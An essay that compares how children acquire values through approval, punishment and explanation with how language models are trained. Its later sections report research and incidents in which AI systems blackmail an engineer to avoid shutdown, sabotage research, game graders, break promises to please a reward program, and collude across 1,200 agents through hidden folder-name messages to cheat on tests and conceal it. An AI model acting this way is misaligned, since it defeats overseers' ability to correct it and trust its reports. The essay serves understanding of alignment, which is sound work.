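These four conditions are inferred from the learning rule and the problem of credit assignment. No experiment has varied all four separately, though several studies of upbringing are relevant to individual conditions.

Approval affects nearly every child, because nearly all children want their parents to like them. It can also reward a child many times a day, and even more often if Byrnes is right that people find imagined approval rewarding. But as with Tom and his toy lorry, Nina's mother can't see which motive she is rewarding.

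A parent can use an argument to name the motive. If Nina's mother says "your brother got the blame for what you did", Nina learns what made the lie wrong, which she could not learn from a frown. But the argument will motivate her only if she cares about her brother, and she may learn to repeat it without caring any more than before. Arguments are also much rarer than smiles, and a single conversation, as in the canvassing experiments, has only a small lasting effect.

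Arguments and approval can both be inconsistent. Nina's friends may admire a clever liar, and she will hear arguments for lying as well as against it. Her parents may also lie to her. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes how Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested the effect of an adult's lie on 186 children aged 3 to 7. An adult told half of them that there was a huge bowl of sweets in the next room, then admitted that this was a trick to get them to come and play. Later the adult told each child not to look at a toy and left them alone with it. Among the school-age children who had been lied to, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of those denied it. Among the other school-age children, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of those denied it. Younger children behaved much the same whether or not they had been lied to. One lie from a stranger probably didn't change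 anyone's values, but the experiment shows how easily an adult's example can work against what adults tell children about honesty.

### Honesty when nobody is watching

The problem of rewarding a display can arise even if Nina's mother never sends a mixed signal. Suppose honesty costs Nina 0.5 each time, because she loses a biscuit or has to own up to something. Her mother's approval is worth 1, but her mother sees only one occasion in four. If lying brings neither gain nor loss, Nina has three ways to behave:

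| What Nina does | When watched (1 in 4) | When not watched (3 in 4) | Average per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is always honest | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Is honest only when watched | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is never honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nina does best by being honest only when her mother is looking. If she can tell when her mother is looking, the learning rule will raise what she expects from honesty at those times and lower it at others. She doesn't have to calculate this or plan to deceive anyone.

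More approval doesn't solve the problem. If approval were worth 3, she would get 0.25 from always being honest and 0.625 from being honest only when watched. The difference is always what she loses by being honest when unwatched, here 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, however pleased her mother is.

The result changes if Nina can't tell when her mother is watching, because she then has to behave the same way all the time. If approval is worth 1, always being honest gives her −0.25 and never being honest gives her 0, so she does better never to be honest. Constant honesty is the better choice only if approval is worth more than 2, or if her mother sees more than half of what she does. Enough hidden supervision can therefore produce honest behavior everywhere, but it may still not lead her to value honesty. A girl who tells the truth because her mother might be listening could stop when she leaves home,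 much as a believer who tells the truth only because she fears God is watching might stop after losing her faith.

The example leaves out guilt. If every lie made Nina feel bad by more than 0.5, she would be honest even when alone. Real children seem to have some such feeling. *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty* summarises earlier experiments which found that older children and adolescents, like adults, have an inner aversion to lying. Approval will teach honesty as a value only if it helps to build this aversion, or a liking for the truth, and the table can't show whether it does.

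### Lying in a punitive school

Many parents and teachers punish lies as well as praising honesty. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee tested three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. Teachers at one school routinely beat, slapped or pinched children in public, for offences as small as forgetting a pencil, according to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). Teachers at the other school scolded children or gave them time-outs. Each child played a guessing game, and most peeked at a toy when the experimenter left the room.

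At the punitive school, 94% of the children who peeked denied it, compared with 54% at the other school, according to Carol Church, who writes on family life for the University of Florida. The children who lied at the punitive school also lied better. When the experimenter asked what the toy was, they were more likely to pretend not to know or to give a wrong answer on purpose, while liars at the other school tended to blurt out its name. In other studies, children don't usually lie this well until they are six or seven.

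A small calculation suggests why harsh punishment can encourage lying. Suppose Nina has broken a vase, and her mother finds out about one lie in four. If Nina confesses, she receives a punishment, P. If she lies, she receives P only when her mother finds out, so on average she avoids three quarters of P. If the punishment is a scolding worth −0.4, lying spares her 0.3, and slight guilt might be enough to stop her. If it is a beating worth −4, lying spares her 3. Her mother could add a further punishment for lying, but it would have to be more than three times as severe as the one for the vase to make confessing the better choice. A school that already beats children over a pencil can't easily add a punishment that severe.

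Talwar and Lee did not assign children to schools, and parents who choose a strict school may also be stricter at home. With only two schools, any other difference between them could also explain the result. However, other evidence also links harsh punishment to dishonesty. In a study of 302 Singaporean families, summarised by the National University of Singapore (NUS (2026)), harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which predicted harsher punishment at nine. Parents in this cycle may think the child needs a stronger signal when their punishment is contributing to the dishonesty.

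Talwar also led an experiment with 372 children, described in McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*, that compared fear of punishment with other reasons to tell the truth. About two thirds of the children peeked at a toy, and about two thirds of those lied about it. Children who feared punishment told the truth less often than those the researchers asked to be truthful, either to please the adult or because it was right. Younger children responded more to pleasing the adult, and older ones to doing right. An argument about right and wrong may therefore have little effect until a child has some standards of her own. But the researchers measured only one answer, a few minutes later, so they tested what motivated the children at the time, not what the appeal taught them.

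Elizabeth Gershoff's review, *Corporal punishment by parents and associated child behaviors and experiences* (2002), also found that physical punishment was associated with more immediate obedience (d = 1.13) but less moral internalisation, or adoption of moral rules as one's own (d = −0.33). The second result is weak evidence that punishment causes harm, because parents may hit children more often if the children already ignore what they are told. But it doesn't support the idea that obedience gradually turns into a value.

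### Parents whose affection depends on conduct

For a child, approval can be a sign of whether her parents love her, rather than a small, separate reward as in the honesty example. In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) asked 110 university students how much their parents' affection had depended on what the students did in four areas: helping others, schoolwork, sport, and hiding fear or anger. The students also reported how often they now did these things and whether they felt compelled or free to choose.

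| Correlation with affection that depended on conduct | Helping others (mothers, fathers) | Range across all four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling an inner compulsion | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.53 |
| Feeling a sense of choice | 0.00, −0.07 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| How often the student does it | 0.16, 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.32 |

Conditional affection was associated with a strong sense of pressure to help people but with only slightly more helping. Its correlation with helping was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between students. In schoolwork, it had no reliable link with behavior.

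Assor and his colleagues call the result introjection, which means taking in a rule without accepting its value as one's own. The person follows the rule even when her parents are absent, because her self-esteem depends on it. This goes further than the compliance in Nina's example. If her mother's coldness after a lie leaves Nina feeling worthless whenever she lies, that feeling may reduce the value of lying to her by more than 0.5, and she will then be honest when alone. Approval can evidently affect more than the behavior people show to others, but it may strengthen a need to feel acceptable rather than a concern for the truth.

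All of this evidence comes from what students remembered and reported about themselves. Those who were unhappy may have recalled their parents as colder than they were, and anxious parents may pass on anxiety through their genes. Roth, Assor and colleagues reduced the first problem in *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard* by gathering reports from several sources in two studies of 169 and 156 Israeli ninth-graders. Withdrawing affection predicted resentment towards parents, while giving extra affection for good conduct predicted inner compulsion. Adolescents felt they had more choice if their parents considered their point of view and put less pressure on them. So even warm approval seems to have a drawback when it is conditional, though these studies can't show that it caused the compulsion.

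### Rewards and lost interest

Approval may also weaken an existing motive. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, when no certificate was on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised. Since the surprise certificate did no harm, a likely explanation is that children who drew to get a certificate came to see drawing as something one does for that reason.

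Researchers long disputed how generally rewards undermine people's interest in an activity. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their earlier meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which had found harm only under narrow conditions that teachers could easily avoid. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that promised rewards such as money or prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity, with effect sizes from −0.28 to −0.40. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that rewards did harm only when people already enjoyed the activity and the rewards were tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks.

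The two camps disagree more about what to tell teachers than about the drawing experiment. They also agree that praise differs from prizes. In Deci's analysis, praise increased the time people chose to spend on an activity (d = 0.33), though the effect was smaller for children than for college students. This is encouraging for approval as a training signal, since approval such as a smile is more like praise than like a prize.

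Whether a reward does harm should therefore depend on the value a parent is trying to teach. Few children enjoy admitting what they did wrong, so a reward for honesty has little existing interest to weaken. Toddlers often help without prompting, so a reward for kindness could weaken an interest they already have. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

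### Discipline that explains the harm

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought parents could do better by combining the two signals. In 1967, he and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished three kinds of discipline. A father whose son has pushed another boy off a swing can use his power, by shouting or taking away a toy. He can withdraw his love, by refusing to speak to his son. Or he can point out that the other boy is crying and has hurt his knee. Hoffman called this third kind other-oriented induction.

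According to Yavuz, Dys and Malti (2022), Hoffman preferred the explanation because it can help a child connect what he did with the harm it caused, and so feel sympathy and guilt about that harm. The father's displeasure gets his son's attention, and the explanation makes the reason for it clear. Without the explanation, the boy might conclude only that he shouldn't push people when his father is there. Hoffman also thought that too much anger would make the explanation less effective, because a frightened child thinks about himself instead of the harm he caused.

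Explaining to children how they have hurt someone is the best candidate for a signal that strengthens their concern for others, since guilt about the harm doesn't depend on who was watching. The evidence is consistent with this but not strong. Yavuz and colleagues surveyed the caregivers of 301 Canadian children aged four, six and eight. Children whose caregivers explained the harm tended to show more sympathy, and more sympathetic children tended to be more helpful. Showing disappointment had a similar link with helpfulness, though at age four it was unrelated to sympathy. A single survey can't establish whether the explanations or the sympathy came first, and caregivers may explain more to sympathetic children because they are easier to reason with.

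### Resistance to argument as protection

Explanations still have to be persuasive, and most of the evidence suggests that people are hard to persuade. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks this is partly a good thing. In *The Argumentative Theory*, he argues that reasoning evolved so that people could convince others and judge other people's attempts to convince them. People are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but demanding when they hear one that challenges them, because they don't want to be swayed by a bad one. If a single talk could persuade Nina to value honesty, a boy who wanted help stealing biscuits could just as easily talk her out of it.

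In Mercier's example, Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn and tells Sarah that it would shorten his commute. Sarah may accept that this counts in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer the larger flat in Soho. An experimenter who recorded only her choice would conclude that the argument had failed, though Sarah had given it reasonable weight. Mercier expects arguments to work best when people disagree and can reply to each other, since Martin can then answer Sarah's actual objection. If he sends a text and can't respond to her objection, she may end up more certain that she was right.

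The learning rule shows how slow uptake could help. If each argument moves a person only 2% of the way towards its conclusion, one misleading argument does almost no damage, but fifty arguments for the same conclusion move her 64% of the way (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Nobody has shown that arguments about values add up like this. If they do, a person who changes slowly will be influenced mainly by considerations that keep coming up, and less by whoever spoke to her last.

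Resistance is only a strength, though, if people resist bad arguments more than good ones. They resisted the absurd advice about the laptop but hardly noticed the AI persuaders' false claims. Resistance also protects bad values, as it did for years in Megan Phelps-Roper's case. Mercier expects people to recognise a strong argument even from someone they distrust, but Phelps-Roper seems to have needed friendship first. His theory may fit puzzles and flats better than values, because people can check arguments about puzzles and flats and have less to lose by accepting them.

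### Where each signal works well

Approval should work best for conduct that soon becomes worthwhile without it. Suppose Nina's friends come to trust her because she is honest, and their trust is worth 0.6 to her each time. Honesty then leaves her 0.1 better off even when her mother isn't watching, so she has a reason to stay honest after she leaves home. She needed approval only in the early years, much as Jane might need the chocolate only for her first symphonies. If honesty remains a large sacrifice and the child knows when adults are looking, approval will mostly teach her to look honest.

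An argument should work best when it starts from something the listener cares about, when she can respond, and when she meets the same consideration again in new cases. It should do little for a small child who has few standards it can appeal to, or for someone whose friends reward the opposite conduct every day. These predictions come from the calculations and from studies of separate parts of the problem. A proper test would assign some parents to praise and others to explain, then observe how their children behave in private years later.

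In a German mentoring programme, volunteers spent an afternoon a week with children from disadvantaged families. The economists Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse later measured the children's honesty with a die-rolling game, as IZA's *Children’s honesty influenced by social environment and upbringing* (2024) reports. *Why do some children tell lies, while others prefer honesty?* reports that about 44% of the mentored children lied about their rolls, compared with 58% of similar children without a mentor. The mentoring took only an afternoon a week, so a signal may not have to be frequent if it comes from someone the child trusts. But the mentors talked with the children, showed them affection and set an example, so we can't tell which of these made the children more honest.

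## What human value formation tells us about training AI systems

Nobody knows which part of the German mentoring made the children more honest, but AI developers can run a more controlled experiment. They can train one copy of a language model on explanations and another on examples, then compare how the two behave in a situation that neither was trained on.

Here, a model's "values" are patterns in what it chooses across many situations, such as whether it deceives people to finish a task. This definition leaves open whether a model cares about anything the way a person does.

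### Three stages of training

A model stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers usually adjust them in three stages.

The model first learns to predict text. Suppose a page contains the words "Always tell the truth", and after the first three words the model gives "truth" a probability of 0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score of "truth" in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.6, and to lower the score of every other word in proportion to the probability the model gave it. As in the learning rule for Tom's smiles, the size of the adjustment depends on the prediction error. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue texts as different as sermons and ransom notes.

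Next, developers apply the same method to example conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like.

In the last stage of training, reinforcement, the model produces several answers to one question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks the result. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains the weakness of using a program, which checks only the final answer while training reinforces all the steps that led to it. Cheating that produces a correct answer is therefore reinforced as much as honest work. This is the same credit assignment problem as in the example of Tom and his red boots.

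| Stage | Proposed human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Absorbing a culture | The model has no inborn likes and dislikes |
| Imitating examples | Copying admired people | Developers choose whom the model copies |
| Reinforcement | Approval and disapproval | The grader may be a program that checks only results |

Predicting text is similar to what Millidge thinks children do when they learn words such as "fair". But a girl in Gujarat hears mostly what her own community thinks, while a model's training text includes the views of people in Gujarat and Texas, and of fictional villains. The model learns to predict all of these characters without becoming any one of them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found signs of this in Claude, Anthropic's model. In an invented scenario that tempted an AI to sabotage cancer research, the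 model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in science fiction.

The stages of AI training also come in nearly the reverse of a child's order. A baby feels pleasure and pain before she learns words, and her culture then teaches her what to call those feelings and what to direct them at. A language model learns words first, so by the time it is trained with reward, it can already describe honesty, flattery and fraud in detail.

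### Arguments in conversation and arguments in training

When a user argues with a model, the argument can affect its next answers but doesn't change its parameters. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend* notes that a model learns from the answers it produces during reinforcement learning but, at present, not from those it produces for users. If one user talks a model out of its objection to factory farming, the next user will find the objection intact. A change in values is lasting by definition, so a conversation can't change such a model's values. The nearest human case is a patient who can follow an argument but can't form new memories.

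If developers put an argument into a model's training text, training changes the model's parameters whether or not the argument is any good, and without the model agreeing to it. A person given the same argument can stop reading or distrust the writer, and even someone who has to keep reading can think of objections. Training bypasses all of these defences, and the same procedure would work for the opposite conclusion.

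The form of a training text affects how well a model learns the facts in it. Kutasov and colleagues taught models the same facts about Claude's intended character, either through documents or through questions and answers in a chat. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall. The researchers' explanation is that a model has already learned many true things from documents, whereas chat examples full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. This is a little like a person trusting one source more than another, although it involves no decision to trust.

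Companies may eventually let models' parameters change with use. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the debate over whether this is necessary, since a model might one day hold six months of work experience in one very long conversation. If parameters did change with use, users' arguments and flattery would become training signals, and their small effects could add up over months, which they can't do now.

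### Four views of the comparison

Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope, who proposed shard theory, cite people as proof that reward can produce agents who care about others. Nobody has an inborn reward for justice, yet crude rewards such as sugar and smiles have led many people to make sacrifices for strangers. If that is how it happened, developers need to find out which rewards, in which order, lead to caring, rather than write down a perfect goal. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a 2023 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Pope went much further and said that alignment, the task of making AI act as people intend, "has been basically solved". Shapira objected that the evidence came from systems with limited abilities. Someone who surveyed the earth a million years ago would have seen fish that swim and beavers that build dams, but would not have predicted that a species would go to the moon.

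Human development shows that reward can lead to caring, but not that it usually does. The same process has also produced swindlers and torturers, and it relied on rewards that evolution had already shaped. Steven Byrnes thinks those inborn rewards are what matters. If people care about others because another person's pleasure feels good and an admired person's contempt feels bad, then a system rewarded for passing coding tests lacks the rewards that made people care. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Shapira, Byrnes argues that we should expect superhuman AI to be ruthless, although today's agents seem friendly. His view can explain that friendliness, since today's models learned from the writing of people who do have social drives. The models could keep some of the manner without the drives, and lose it as reward shapes more of what they do.

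A third view puts less weight on individuals' internal states. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that societies get self-interested people to behave well through formal and informal institutions, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. These institutions classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and people adjust their behaviour accordingly. The talk proposes building AI agents that can recognise and follow such classifications, using reinforcement to reward models for justifying their conduct well in debate, and having juries of citizens oversee models.

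The Saudi husbands and the Rwandan radio listeners support the idea that shared norms can change people's conduct without changing their private views. But institutions influence people partly because people fear disgrace and exclusion, and partly because their neighbours can see much of what they do. An agent without that fear would be in Nina's position, with good reason to behave well only where the jury was looking. Rewarding justifications is also risky, since Haidt's work suggests that people can fluently defend a judgement with reasons that played no part in forming it.

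Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses how people apply their values to cases that nobody has considered. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people may still want it extended in their own way, which they can't fully describe. Teaching an AI to do this may be more like acculturating it into human habits of reflection than like teaching it mathematics.

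Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to reflect as people do from its disposition to do so. He expects very capable systems to know how people would think a question through, so he worries mainly about disposition. There is also no experiment that could show a grader which answer to an ethical question is right. He does not think an AI needs to share human values in every detail, since a slightly different idea of honesty would still rule out ordinary lies. He considers manipulation a harder case, because an AI that could influence people in ways they can't follow would need to share their sense of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and to extend it to new cases as they would. Reflection can also weaken good values, since an AI that starts out committed to honesty might conclude after more thought that other values outweigh it.

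### Teaching conduct and teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether explanations do more than examples. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov's team measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. On average, it did so in 22% of trials.

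They began with the obvious remedy. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that faces a similar temptation and resists it, and trained the model to imitate them. They then made another set in which the assistant also resists but discusses its ethical reasons as it does so. Finally, they tried something quite different, in which the dilemma belongs to the user. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. (The constitution is a 20,000-word document on the character and values that Anthropic intends Claude to have. It has a role in both imitation and reinforcement, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*.)

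| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Training on the advice set worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate, broader automated audit, where training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included test-like dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

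In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts as it handled self-criticism or set a boundary. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

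These results seem to support Hoffman's view that discipline works best with an explanation, but the sets differed in more than the presence of reasons. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The unrevised answers were also thoughtful advice, so the quality of the writing accounts for much of the result. A model may also learn from the reasons as people learn from a role model, by picking up what sort of character talks this way, without being persuaded by the argument itself.

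A team led by Chloe Li separated the effect of reasons from that of conduct more cleanly, as The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports. The team first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, by pro-American values for one copy and by affordability for the other. Both copies then learned those preferences from the same examples, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first copy favoured pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Since the examples were the same, only the explanations can account for the difference. The documents had to present the behaviour as a result of the value, as mentioning both in the same text was not enough.

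Nobody can run this experiment on Nina. If two girls tell the truth equally often, one because lies hurt people and the other because lies get found out, they should behave differently when they could lie without being caught. Li's team also tested the method on AI agents that learn they will be shut down, and misconduct fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The team did not test whether the effect persists after reinforcement.

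Still, the documents influenced the model differently from the way arguments influence people. On Hume's view, an argument about pigs moves only someone who already cares about suffering. A document that describes Claude as honest gives the model a character description to continue, without arguing for honesty or appealing to a prior concern. The closest human equivalent is growing up with a family story about what kind of people we are.

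Even then, the model may not fully absorb the description. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a trained model what Claude thinks and what the model itself thinks, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. They also warn that their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, so a model that passes them all might still do harm in other situations.

### What reward strengthens besides the right answer

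Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. They borrow an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, T is the share of answers that show it, and ω is the factor by which training makes each answer more or less likely. The trait becomes more common if training tends to make the answers that show it more likely, whether or not the trait was the reason for the reward.

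Suppose a model faces sums with four possible answers, and each sum comes with a hint that is right 75% of the time. In 100 answers, the model follows the hint 40 times and is right 30 times. It works out the other 60 itself and is right in half of them. The grader rewards only correct answers. If training makes each correct answer 10% more likely, each wrong one must become 15% less likely to keep the total at 100. The share of answers that follow the hint becomes:

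30 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.85 = 41.5

It has risen from 40% to 41.5% in one round, although the grader never looked at the hint. If the hint were right only 25% of the time, the same calculation would give 39%, so the habit would die out.

Soubki and colleagues ran this on a small language model for 100 rounds. When at least half of the hints in training had been right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. People also rely on others they have learned are usually right, which is how social proof works. But the model followed wrong answers much more often than Asch's students, who gave the majority's wrong answer about a third of the time. The students could see the lines for themselves, while such a small model may have had little ability to do the arithmetic and check the hint.

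Worse habits can spread the same way. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four kinds of game, each with a loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points to automated test environments as a source of trouble. The scorer in these environments checks only whether the agent finished the task, so it rewards finishing even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

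A model could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, so observing its behavior can't show which kind of model it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

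The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use, while their response to other authorities changed comparatively little. In Kelman's terms this is compliance, because the behavior depends on what the party controlling the rewards is believed to want. The calculation for Nina predicts the same behavior for a learner that can tell what earns approval.

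On the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer than before, perhaps because they brought honesty to mind, which makes the figures harder to interpret. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that the method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after reinforcement. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce the effect, or o3's run may have been unusual.

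To choose between such explanations, researchers need to measure what makes a trait spread during reinforcement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for doing so. The variety of training tasks could matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

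Suppose a strategy becomes 1% more common, relative to the alternatives, each time it helps. A habit suited to one kind of task helps only on that kind, while working out what the grader wants helps on all of them. Over 1,000 rounds, this general strategy grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With two kinds of task, each habit gets 500 rounds and grows 145-fold, so the general strategy gains on it by a factor of about 145. With ten kinds, each habit gets 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold, so the general strategy gains by a factor of about 7,700. A general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the habits would therefore stay behind them with two kinds of task but overtake them with ten.

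Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster when they made their safety training more varied by adding descriptions of software tools and a wider range of instructions. Both findings make sense if variety favours general strategies of every kind. Honesty is also a general strategy, but it earns as much reward as pleasing the grader only if graders reward honesty everywhere.

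### Narrow lessons and whole characters

Narrow training can have broad effects on an AI model, though shard theory would lead us to expect narrow ones. Owain Evans and his colleagues found this in 2025 after training a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. The model then suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, offered money-making tips that all involved theft or violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a later experiment, a model that had learned to give birds their nineteenth-century names began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

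No human lesson of that size has such an effect. A programmer who takes a job writing spyware may become more cynical, but he is unlikely to start admiring Hitler. Half an hour of praise for kindness moved Arieli's students by less than half a standard deviation. Models probably differ because they have learned to predict thousands of characters, and flawed code is evidence about which of them is speaking. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the code was just as bad but no longer suggested a malicious author, and the wider change did not appear.

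People also draw conclusions about themselves from what they do, but they draw weaker ones when their actions have an innocent explanation. Festinger made a similar claim about the students who were paid $20 to lie. Decades of other evidence, though, help keep a person's self-image stable.

Training in good conduct can also carry over to new situations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models…* describes an experiment in which researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and cheating, and training without health or science conversations improved results on health tests. The conversations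 covered medicine, law, teaching and engineering, which may be why their effects carried over when those of Anthropic's test-like dilemmas did not.

A study from August 2026 by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic points to the opposite conclusion. They trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, where tasks were faulty or impossible and cheating was rewarded. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated readily on anything that looked like a graded task but otherwise behaved like the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

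This version of Claude resembles shard theory's example of a man who is generous at home and ruthless at the office. One explanation, from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, is that quick reflexes, such as a clickbait style of writing, carry over from training to ordinary use, but models plan toward a goal only where that goal is present. This would fit many current models. If it is right, cheating learned in graded tasks may do little harm in ordinary conversation. It could still do harm when an agent works alone for days on a task with a measurable result, because that situation is much like a graded task.

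### Drift and pressure

Lasting values would also have to survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also encouraged. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewards determine a model's actions more than its motives, so a character formed by imitation may not last through reinforcement learning. The o3 results are consistent with this concern, although o3's run had no safety training that could have countered the change.

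Without a steady standard, a model's values can drift in very different directions. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model score its own answers from 0 to 9, mostly to questions about itself and moral dilemmas, and used the scores as rewards. All sixty runs began with the same parameters and used the same questions in the same order, but one ended as a party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another praised its own drafts as worth full marks. Before training, the model had always denied having feelings, and afterwards many versions claimed them. Identical twins raised together also come to differ, but much less. Zhong calls it a toy project, and such a small model may be unusually easy to change. Still, it shows that small accidents early in training can grow when a learner's own judgement supplies the reward, with no parents,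 friends or facts to correct it.

Real agents do influence one another. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026, AI agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way into a company system and left messages for each other in the names of empty folders. About 1,200 agents joined in over five days, working together to get the answers to their tests and to hide that they had done so. The agents had similar training and the same tasks, so each might have done the same if it had found the opening alone, even though the episode looks like a conversion that spread from friend to friend. This is the homophily problem in an extreme form, because copies of one model resemble each other more than any group of friends does.

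Asch's test needs changing before we can use it to study a model's values. Asking people again in private, after the group has gone, helps show whether the group convinced them. A model that starts a new conversation will return to its old answer either way, because its parameters are the same. Developers would need to train the model on the record of the group's discussion and then test it on related issues. The OpenAI experiment bears on part of this. Hostile instructions that badly disrupted the ordinary model had far less effect on the one trained in good traits, and later harmful training eroded those traits less. The experiment did not test pressure from a friendly, unanimous group.

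### Which parts of the comparison hold

The analogy between children and models is best supported for reward. In both, reward strengthens whatever led up to it, including motives that nobody intended, and a learner that can tell when it is being judged, and by whom, may adapt to the judge. The advice to parents to name the motive and explain the harm also has a counterpart in training models. The evidence for it is better in models than in children, because Li's team could hold conduct fixed and vary only the explanation.

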